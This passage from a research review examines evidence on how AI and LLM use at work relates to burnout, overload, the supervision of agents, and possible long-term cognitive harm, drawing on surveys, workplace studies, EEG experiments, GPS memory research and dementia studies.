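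Frequent AI users were more burned out where there was no clear plan, and the difference mostly disappeared where there was one. The paper's abstract says that a clear plan tends to reverse the link, but the estimates don't show a reversal. Makridis argues that workers benefit from AI when managers explain what it is for and staff trust them enough to experiment.

The evidence for burnout is weaker when Makridis compares each person only with themselves at other times, which removes lasting differences between people, such as ambition or a gloomy outlook. In this comparison, a clear plan no longer made a detectable difference to how AI use related to burnout or satisfaction, though frequent users still gained slightly more in engagement (0.06 standard deviations). Much of the pattern in the table may therefore come from differences between the people who work in well-run and badly run organisations.

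People who changed employer provide a closer test, because they moved from one management to another, and their results are the most striking. But this part of the analysis has fewer than 4,000 observations, and people choose when to leave and where to go. Someone may take a demanding job that involves a lot of AI and be exhausted by the job rather than by the AI. Makridis also had to guess who had moved by looking for people whose reported time with their employer fell.

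Whether a company has a "clear plan" is the employee's opinion, so two people at the same company can give different answers. A burned-out employee may be less inclined to say that management communicates clearly. The same mood would then affect the answers about both burnout and the plan, even if the plan had no effect on anyone.

### Many technologies under one name

These surveys define "AI" very differently. The Finnish question lists chatbots, speech recognition, machine vision, machine translation and data analysis. Gallup defines it for respondents as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs, which would include an excavator's automatic grade control. If LLMs increased stress and machine translation reduced it, a survey that asked about both together might find no effect.

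People who use AI also differ from those who don't, as the Finnish results for job satisfaction show. In Gallup's data for early 2026, 46% of people with household incomes of at least $180,000 used AI frequently, compared with about 19% of those below $48,000. Researchers can adjust for income and occupation, and with panel data they can remove any difference that stays the same over time. But if a worker gets a new project that brings both an LLM and a tighter deadline, the stress of the deadline will look like an effect of the LLM, even in panel data. Surveys of employed people also leave out anyone who has quit because of burnout, which is the healthy worker effect again.

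This research mostly measures how people say they feel, sometimes with a single question, and hardly any of it measures illness. *OSH Pulse*, a 2022 telephone survey of 27,242 European employees, came somewhat closer to measuring illness. It asked whether people had experienced stress, depression, anxiety, pain or other health problems that their work had caused or made worse, according to *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, which uses the survey's data. Respondents still had to judge the cause themselves.

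Research on machine operators is well ahead of research on AI in measuring health objectively. The Swedish study of herniated discs used hospital records rather than workers' own reports of back pain. Similar work on AI should be possible in Finland, where Bryson and colleagues linked their survey to official records of employment and earnings. They cite an earlier Finnish study that used registers to examine how engagement related to later disability pensions. Researchers could link AI use to sick leave or prescriptions in the same way, although LLMs are new and any effect on serious illness may take years to appear.

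### Reviews of the evidence

In *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health*, Rabasa-Martín and Martínez-Jarreta (2026) reviewed 43 sources, including 20 reports and other documents from institutions. They concluded that AI and digital technology are consistently associated with stress from technology, more intense work, job insecurity, less autonomy and a blurred line between work and home. They identified algorithmic management and digital monitoring as major sources of stress, anxiety and burnout. They also found benefits, such as efficiency and flexibility, especially where workers had training and support.

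"Consistently" overstates the evidence. This scoping review mapped published research but didn't assess the quality of the studies. It covered AI together with remote work, online platforms and other digital technology, and only nine of its sources were empirical studies of AI. One of those nine, the German panel, found no significant harm to mental health.

The review also seems to misreport the Chinese survey of manufacturing workers. Its table of studies links AI to poorer mental health through a heavier workload, but Wei and Li found better mental health at the automated firms, despite the overtime. The review's findings are best treated as exploratory, which is how Rabasa-Martín and Martínez-Jarreta describe them.

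Even less research covers AI that employers use to protect workers' health. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched six databases for evidence that such tools reduce injury or illness. They found only one medium-quality study, in which a health-promotion chatbot improved muscle and joint symptoms, and concluded that it may be too early to recommend widespread use.

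Jetha, Crouch and colleagues (2025) are conducting a more ambitious review, whose plan they set out in *Artificial intelligence in the workplace*. It is a living systematic review, meaning that it is updated as new studies appear. They intend to search four databases every six to twelve months for ten years, looking for effects on injuries, physical and mental illness, and well-being. The Institute for Work & Health in Toronto, where several of them work, plans to publish the results on an online dashboard.

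Two reviewers will grade each study's quality, and studies that score below 50% won't count towards the conclusions. The grade will depend partly on how well the study describes the AI system and the reasons for using it. Many of the surveys above would score poorly on this criterion because their respondents could have had almost any technology in mind.

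## Workplace studies of overload and longer hours with AI

Some researchers study how AI changes the working day by watching people at work or asking about particular tasks. This gives more detail than a national survey, which can find that AI users are more stressed than other workers without showing what has changed in their day. Most of these researchers have studied software companies, where staff adopted LLMs early and use them heavily.

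### Doing more without being asked

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), they observed staff in person two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

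Employees took on tasks that others used to do. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers did engineering work. This made more work for the engineers, who coached these colleagues, corrected their AI-generated code and finished what they left incomplete. Much of this help took place in chat messages or at someone's desk, where a manager might not notice it.

Work also spread into breaks and evenings. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks, so the AI could keep working while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than working, and some people realised only later that their breaks no longer left them rested.

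Many employees also kept several tasks going at once. They wrote code by hand while an AI wrote another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived old projects because an AI could work on them in the background. They then had to keep checking on all of it.

Nobody ordered the workers to do this. AI made tasks easy to start, and trying things out was often enjoyable. As people saw one another get more done, a faster pace became normal, which gave everyone a reason to rely on AI more. One engineer had expected to save time but found that "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more."

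The machines set the pace at the Swedish sawmill, but these employees largely set their own. According to Karasek's theory, people with that much control over a demanding job should feel energised rather than strained. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that people did describe momentum and new abilities while they were prompting. But when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Control may protect people less from strain if they use it to take on more work.

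A study of one company without a comparison group can show how AI leads people to work more, especially when the researchers observe the work in person, but not how common this is or how much of the extra work is due to AI rather than to new customers or unfilled jobs. Ranganathan and Ye give no figures for hours worked. They warn that the overload can lead to burnout but report no measurements of it. Rogelberg's *'AI brain fry' is real* (2026), in Fortune, therefore overstates the result by reporting that the heavier workload led to more burnout. The researchers describe their study as in progress, and no fuller paper seems to have appeared.

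Computer logs could supply some of the missing evidence. *AI Brain Fry*, in the newsletter The Work Forward, cites an analysis by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers. In that analysis, AI users' time on email, messaging and administrative tools more than doubled, and their time for focused work fell by 9%. The newsletter gives no figures for similar people who didn't use AI, so the change may have other causes.

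### "Brain fry"

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The team came mainly from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whose staff took part in the data science trial described earlier. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry"* (2026) gives the wording of the main question. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. A finance director had gone back and forth with an AI for so long that they could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

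The table gives other results that Rogelberg and The Work Forward report.

| Workers | Compared with others |
|---|---|
| AI work needs a lot of oversight | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| Have had brain fry | 34% intend to quit, compared with 25%; 39% more major errors |
| Feel that AI has made them accountable for more | 12% more mental fatigue |
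| Use AI to remove repetitive tasks | Burnout scores 15% lower |
| Managers answer their questions about AI | 15% less mental fatigue |

The 14% rate of reported brain fry is hard to interpret because respondents had to judge whether AI caused their symptoms. Someone with a headache after a long day of prompting has to decide whether the AI, the deadline or a bad night's sleep caused it. The question also covers any past episode, so one bad afternoon counts as much as weekly fatigue.

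These comparisons come from a single survey, so they cannot establish cause. People whose AI output needs close checking may already have harder jobs, and people who are already exhausted may find the same amount of checking more of a burden. Self-reported productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with four or more, but people using four or more may have more complicated work.

Bedard and colleagues found lower burnout scores, but not less mental fatigue, where AI replaced routine or repetitive tasks. Burnout develops over a long period of stress and includes negative feelings about the job, while brain fry is a more sudden kind of fatigue. If the dull tasks had been the restful part of the day, removing them may make people like their jobs more without making them less tired.

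BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI wears people out unless managers redesign the work. The Work Forward's author is a senior adviser to BCG. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but nobody without such an interest has repeated the survey.

### Supervising agents

An analyst who supervises several agents at once, instead of drafting with a chatbot, has to recall what each agent was supposed to do when it finishes. The analyst spends more of the day checking and switching between tasks, and less on the actual work. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes the effect on programmers, who make more small decisions per task, often between alternatives that all look correct at first.

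The Work Forward quotes an estimate by Jason Lemkin, the head of SaaStr, that managing an AI agent takes three to four hours a week, about as long as managing an employee. At that rate, managing ten agents would take 30 to 40 hours a week.

The Microsoft developers in Choudhuri and colleagues' study described a similar change. One had gone "from executing every step myself to orchestrating work streams". Some used agents to plan and write code and to review one another's work. That could reduce how much developers have to check, though another developer still felt responsible for everything agents added to the shared code.

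Responsibility can be a strain in itself. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI. Unlike the American company, this one pushed its staff to use the tools by appointing "AI ambassadors" and having people assess their own use against a "maturity model".

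Staff worried about being held responsible for code they hadn't written, and had to figure out how it worked before they could vouch for it. Some also found their work less meaningful or felt they were losing their craft. Both light users and people who accepted AI had these complaints, so resistance to a new tool doesn't fully explain them. However, Alami and colleagues set out to find psychological downsides, and their interviews can't show whether these outweighed the benefits.

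People may also underestimate how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read short programs, sometimes with a chatbot's help. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated, and the student pressed a button. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. The students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had the chatbot, but they rated their workload about the same with and without it.

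The students also pressed the button 6.9% more slowly during a quiz afterwards, when nobody had AI. White and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra load persists after people stop using the tool. But the code stayed on the screen during the quiz, so students who had relied on the chatbot's explanation may have been slower because they had to read the code properly for the first time. A slower button press is also not the same as exhaustion. But if people don't notice the extra effort, surveys such as BCG's will miss some of it.

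In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days. The developers worked more efficiently and reported feeling less loaded when GitHub Copilot either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat. The benefit was smaller when they used both in the same task. Switching between the two may have taken effort, but they may also have used both on the tasks they found hardest.

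### Developers' well-being

In *At What Cost?*, Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) argue that research on AI in programming has focused on output and neglected stress, burnout and life outside work. Their position paper presents no new data, but two surveys provide some.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. In both surveys, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. They also rated how AI affected their mental effort, their concentration and the feedback they got while working. The share who thought it had made at least one of these worse rose from 14% to 27%.

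That increase is less alarming than it sounds. On average, the engineers still rated all three as better with AI than without it. The feedback rating improved over the six months, and the declines in the other two were small enough to be due to chance. However, the second survey accepted only people who still used AI, so it left out anyone who had stopped using it.

By the second survey, 82% of the engineers said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe call the work that replaced it "supervisory engineering", meaning directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. Yet the engineers reported spending only slightly more time reviewing code, and less time testing it. The researchers suggest that people may not count accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions as reviewing. If so, managers who ask staff how long they spend checking will get too low a figure.

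In *From Gains to Strains*, Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2025) report a one-time survey of 442 developers. Burnout scores were 0.40 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in job demands, and 0.36 lower for each standard deviation increase in job resources (autonomy and opportunities to learn about AI). They conclude that adopting generative AI increases burnout by increasing job demands.

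The survey doesn't establish that. One of its workload questions is whether people have more to do than they can do well, which would probably be linked to burnout with or without AI. One of the burnout questions is also about whether the workload is manageable, so the two measures partly overlap. Pressure from employers to use AI is more specific to the technology, but its separate contribution to the measure of job demands was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). The model also leaves out how often people used AI. The result for autonomy, however, agrees with Karasek's theory and gives employers a reason to let developers decide when AI is worth using.

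### The next task without AI

Using an LLM to make one task easier may make the next one duller. Wu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with more than 3,500 people, summarised in *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (2025). Participants did office tasks, such as writing an email or a performance review. According to Fortune (2025), some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it.

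People wrote better with AI, but when they then did a different task alone, their motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom changed little among people who had worked without AI throughout. AI users also felt less in control during the first task, but their sense of control recovered once they worked alone, so a lasting loss of control can't explain the boredom.

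Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the most stimulating part of a task and leaves people less involved. Another possibility is that working alone may feel slow after instant answers, as Liu and colleagues suggested about fraction problems. The experiments cover one switch between tasks, so they can't show whether people who switch every day get used to it or come to dislike the parts of their job that AI can't do.

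Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) have registered a trial, *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, in which people design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another person. Comparing the two groups could show whether working with AI affects motivation differently from working with a person.

### Untested remedies

Ranganathan and Ye want companies to adopt an "AI practice", a set of habits that limit how far AI-assisted work spreads. Before a major decision, for example, a team would stop to hear one argument against it. Staff would get AI updates in batches instead of one at a time, and have protected time to concentrate and to talk to colleagues. Bedard recommends training, and redesigning jobs instead of adding AI to everything people already do. Wu and colleagues suggest starting the day with demanding work done alone and leaving AI-assisted tasks for later. Alami and colleagues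 want employers to count checking as real work and stop tying AI use to individual assessment.

These are reasonable ideas, but none of the researchers reports testing them. The closest evidence for a remedy is the lower fatigue among people with helpful managers, but good managers probably reduce fatigue in many ways unrelated to AI. Guizani and colleagues call for research on which measures work, and in what kinds of workplace.

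Two papers offer a little more evidence on how to divide a task. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares several arrangements for creative work and finds that more than one saves time. But when people have only a passive role in the early creative stage, they can be less satisfied and produce worse work, and the effect may be greater for stronger writers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more meaningful when they dealt with an AI directly and took part in decisions. An analyst might therefore do better to outline a report before handing any of it to an agent, though people who are more satisfied with a task aren't necessarily less tired at the end of the week.

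A company could test some of these remedies fairly cheaply by randomly choosing teams to receive AI updates in batches, or to run no more than three agents at a time. After a few months, it could compare their errors, hours and fatigue with other teams'. It should measure hours with computer logs as well as questionnaires, because people may not count a prompt sent at lunch as work. The extra work at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied was voluntary, so employees might use any time a new rule saved to do more work.

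## Brain measurements and job histories as evidence on lasting cognitive harm

Tiredness after a day of working with AI usually passes with rest. A more serious worry is that years of relying on LLMs could weaken memory or reasoning in general, or even raise the risk of dementia. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI developers have largely ignored this danger. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten about threats to cognition or mental health. Psychologists and doctors mostly publish elsewhere, so that count understates the research. But LLMs are too new for anyone to have followed their users into old age, so the evidence so far comes from brain recordings of people writing essays, tests of drivers who use satellite navigation, and the job histories of older people.

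### Brain activity during essay writing

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical signals (electroencephalography, or EEG). For three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools. Only 18 people took part in a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. The study took four months.

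The researchers measured connectivity, which is how closely the signals at two electrodes are statistically related. It was strongest in people who used no tools, weaker in search engine users and weakest in ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after writing them.

Composing an essay and prompting a chatbot are different activities, so we would expect the brain recordings to differ. That difference doesn't show that anyone's brain had become less capable, just as a shoulder muscle that works less inside an exoskeleton hasn't necessarily wasted away.

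Weaker brain connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that it could reflect shifts in attention, a different strategy or lower motivation. The study's researchers also counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the counts don't show how strong the connection was in either group. In the beta frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these stronger connections than the group without tools.

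Only the fourth session provides evidence on effects that outlast the tool. People who had moved from ChatGPT to writing alone had weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta bands, and Kosmyna and colleagues call the accumulated harm from relying on an LLM "cognitive debt". But the comparison group had already written three essays unaided in the study, so missed practice could explain the difference. Everyone was also returning to a familiar topic, and no group kept the same tool as before. According to Stanković and colleagues, the memory results are inconsistent, with one part of the paper reporting that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the group that switched to ChatGPT, and another part reporting the opposite.

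The study was also small for the number of comparisons it made. Stanković and colleagues calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more common standard of 80% would require fewer, but 18 is still very few. The original researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without fully explaining how they chose the pairs or corrected for the number of tests. Even if there were no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold would produce about 50 significant results.

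In one of the clearer findings, search engine users could quote their essays as well as people without tools, even though they had outside help. This suggests a simpler explanation than cognitive debt, which is that ChatGPT users may have remembered less because they had written fewer of the words.

The project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, describes the study as preliminary. It notes that the participants came from a few neighbouring universities and that EEG can't precisely locate activity deep in the brain, such as in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. *PAUSE* (September 2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, still cited the study as a preprint. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

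*The extended hollowed mind*, a review, reports that other studies have found signs of lower mental load while people use LLMs. It also reports up to 55% less "cortical activity" during AI-assisted writing, apparently referring to the essay study. That study analysed connectivity, not signal power, so the figure doesn't mean that people's brains were half as active. A planned trial, *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, will randomly assign students to write with or without ChatGPT and track their eye movements and pupil size. It could show more reliably whether ChatGPT reduces effort during writing, but not whether any effect lasts.

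### Satellite navigation and memory for places

Satellite navigation is probably the closest comparison among tools people have used for longer. A driver who follows spoken directions doesn't need to notice landmarks or keep track of where the car is. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested whether this affects how well people navigate without help. They recruited 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated how many hours each had used GPS.

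The drivers explored virtual mazes with paths leading out from a central platform and mountains, trees and other landmarks all around. They had to learn which paths contained an object. They could remember where each path lay relative to the landmarks, which depends on the hippocampus. Or they could learn a rule, such as turning left on seeing the pyramids, which depends on a different part of the brain. In one maze, the researchers then offered the paths in new pairs. People who followed the rule now went the wrong way, while those who had learned the layout could still find the objects.

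Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first of these tests and drew less accurate maps of the other maze. Both correlations were −0.22, so GPS experience accounted for only about 5% of the differences between people.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 participants returned for a follow-up. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more on the second test with new pairs (a correlation of −0.68, with a confidence interval from −0.91 to −0.10) and on map drawing (−0.52), but not on the first test (0.05). Seven of the 22 follow-up correlations were significant, all in the direction the researchers had predicted. That is more than chance would predict, but the measures overlap, and two or three unusual people can change a correlation a lot in a group of 13. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions.

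Poor navigators might also use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely, because people who used GPS for more hours didn't rate their own sense of direction as worse. This is less convincing because people weren't good judges of their own navigation. In the first maze, those who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes on the second test. In the other maze, people's ratings were unrelated to how well they did.

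The possible harm was also narrow, since the 13 drivers' scores on general tests of memory and non-verbal intelligence didn't change over the three years. Nobody scanned their brains, so the study can't show whether the hippocampus shrank. Dahmani and Bohbot cite an experiment in which the hippocampus was less active when people followed directions through a film simulation than when they chose the route, but this again measures brain activity only during the task.

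Experiments give firmer evidence that people learn less about a route if GPS guides them along it. In one that Dahmani and Bohbot describe, people who walked six routes with GPS were worse at pointing back to the start than people who had first walked them with a guide. It is much less certain whether using GPS weakens navigation in general, and Topete, He and colleagues (2024) note in *How is GPS used?* that there is still little research on this. If the comparison with LLMs holds, an analyst who always delegates the structure of a report might get worse at structuring reports, but the comparison gives no reason to expect the analyst to forget names or appointments.

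### Routine work and dementia in Norway

Dementia researchers need subjects who are already old, and they can look back at the jobs those people held. According to the cognitive reserve hypothesis, mentally stimulating work helps the brain cope with damage, so symptoms appear later.

Edwin, Håberg and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectories of Occupational Cognitive Demands and Risk of Mild Cognitive Impairment*, tested this on about 7,000 people in Norway. They used official registers to find which jobs people had held between 30 and 65, and rated each job by how routine its tasks were. Clinicians then assessed the participants for dementia and mild cognitive impairment, a smaller decline in memory or thinking.

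People in the most routine jobs were more likely to have dementia. But the link shrank when the researchers adjusted for education and was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for other differences, according to a summary by the neurologist Molano (2024).

Education could explain much of the pattern. People who do well at school tend to get less routine jobs, and whatever helped them at school may also protect them from dementia or help them do better on the tests used to diagnose it. The review *Contribution of education, occupation and cognitively stimulating activities* notes that researchers have had trouble separating the effect of a job from the effects of education and literacy. Adjusting for education helps, but two people who left school at the same age can still differ in ability, health and family background.

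Routine jobs, such as cleaning or factory work, may also be physically demanding. *Trajectories of occupational physical activity and risk of later-life mild cognitive impairment* reports that, in the same group of Norwegians, 15.4% of people whose jobs had been physically demanding throughout their careers had dementia, compared with 8.8% of those with consistently light jobs. After adjustment, the ratio was still 1.34. It is hard to tell whether the routine or the physical demands mattered, or whether low pay or poor health explains both results.

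The participants were at least 69, so the study also left out anyone who had died younger. If routine workers with poor health died before they could develop dementia, routine work would look safer for the brain than it is.

The study is an uncertain guide to LLMs for other reasons. Its participants were born between 1914 and 1949, according to *Kognitivt stimulerende arbejde knyttet til nedsat risiko for demens* (2024), from the Danish dementia centre Videnscenter for Demens, so most had finished their careers before anyone used a chatbot. The ratings also didn't account for differences within an occupation or changes in its work over the years, according to Medical Xpress' *Occupations that are cognitively stimulating may be protective against later-life dementia* (2024). An analyst would therefore get the same rating before and after starting to use an LLM. If the LLM took over the data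 cleaning and left the analyst to interpret the results, the job would become less routine, and the Norwegian findings would suggest a lower risk of dementia.

### Taxi and ambulance drivers

In *Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers*, Patel, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect of one mental demand, navigation, on deaths from Alzheimer's disease. They compared 443 occupations using US death certificates from 2020 to 2022. epocrates' *Lower Alzheimer's disease mortality observed among taxi and ambulance drivers* reports that the disease accounted for 1.03% of deaths among taxi drivers, 0.91% among ambulance drivers and 3.88% across all occupations. The 3.88% may not be adjusted for age, in which case the real gap is smaller than it looks.

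Age at death matters because Alzheimer's mostly kills old people. Suppose that in every occupation it causes 1% of deaths before age 75 and 6% of deaths from 75 onward. If 40% of office workers die before 75, Alzheimer's will cause 4% of their deaths. If 80% of taxi drivers die before 75, it will cause only 2% of theirs, even though driving a taxi gives no protection in this example.

Scimex's *Ambos and taxi drivers have the lowest levels of death from Alzheimer's* reports that taxi and ambulance drivers still had the lowest shares of deaths from Alzheimer's after the researchers adjusted for age and social factors. But those shares also depend on how often the drivers die of other causes. If 80-year-old taxi drivers died of Alzheimer's at the same rate as other people their age but of everything else at twice the rate, the share due to Alzheimer's would be about half as large. Higher death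 rates from other causes are a real possibility for people who sit all day, given the heart disease among London's bus drivers.

Death certificates can also miss dementia. *Mortality in a cohort of transport for London workers* explains that doctors often list it as an underlying condition instead of the immediate cause, so the study did not detect it. If certificates record dementia less often for some occupations than for others, those occupations will look healthier.

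Bus drivers and pilots didn't have the same low share of Alzheimer's deaths. They mostly follow set routes, so this fits the idea that navigating protects the brain. Driving by itself probably doesn't protect it. A review, *Individual sedentary activities and cognitive function in middle-aged and older adults*, describes a study in which people who drove every day had about a 50% higher risk of dementia than people who didn't drive. But the risk was almost the same for people who drove an hour or less a day as for those who drove four hours or more, so something else about drivers may explain the higher risk.

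Selection is another possible explanation, because people with a poor memory for places may avoid driving a taxi or soon give it up. According to BMJ Group (2024), Patel and colleagues consider this unlikely because Alzheimer's symptoms usually start after working age, but they call their findings "hypothesis generating". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it just as likely that good navigators do well in these jobs and have more cognitive reserve to begin with, which would not require any early symptoms.

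*Comparison of Physical, Occupational, and Sociocognitive Characteristics* found higher rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia among Korean taxi drivers employed by companies than among self-employed drivers. Both groups navigate a city, so health and money may matter more than navigation. However, the sample wasn't random and included only men.

If navigating does protect taxi drivers, the study shows a benefit of practising a demanding skill for years. But it doesn't show that drivers who switched to satellite navigation lost that benefit, let alone that analysts would lose a similar one by using an LLM.

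### From an easier task to an older brain

LLM use at work could raise the risk of dementia in this way only if it reduced the mental effort that a task takes. Some evidence, including the EEG recordings, suggests that it can, but the students in White and colleagues' experiment seemed to work harder with a chatbot. People may also redirect their effort. *Associations Between Generative AI Use and Facial Expression-Derived Central Executive Network Indices*, a pilot study, cites research in which AI users spent less effort on finding information and more on checking and improving the AI's output.

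The whole job would then have to become less demanding, with nothing replacing the lost effort. The workplace studies of overload mostly suggest the opposite, because people filled the time they saved with more tasks. The O*NET data offer some support, since total requirements fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, but most of the period they cover was before ChatGPT.

The job would also have to stay that way for years. ChatGPT is four years old, and the average user still spends a small part of the week with such tools. An analyst who was 30 when it came out will turn 70 in 2062. Until then the analyst may change jobs several times, read, learn a language or bring up children. Any of these might make up for a dull job, but studies of LLM users haven't yet measured whether they do.

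Finally, lower demands would have to cause cognitive impairment, not merely be more common among people already at risk. The Norwegian and American studies are consistent with a causal effect, but education, selection and deaths from other causes could explain much of what they found. Randomised trials have shown that people can do worse on a task, such as working with fractions, after using an LLM, but a lower score of this kind is not a sign of dementia.

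The second step is the most doubtful at present, because it depends on how employers use the time that LLMs save. Even busy work may not be stimulating. If Karasek was right that passive jobs weaken people's problem-solving, an analyst who spends the day questioning and correcting the output of five agents may be exhausted, but has less reason to worry about dementia than one who spends it approving nearly perfect drafts and waiting for the next.
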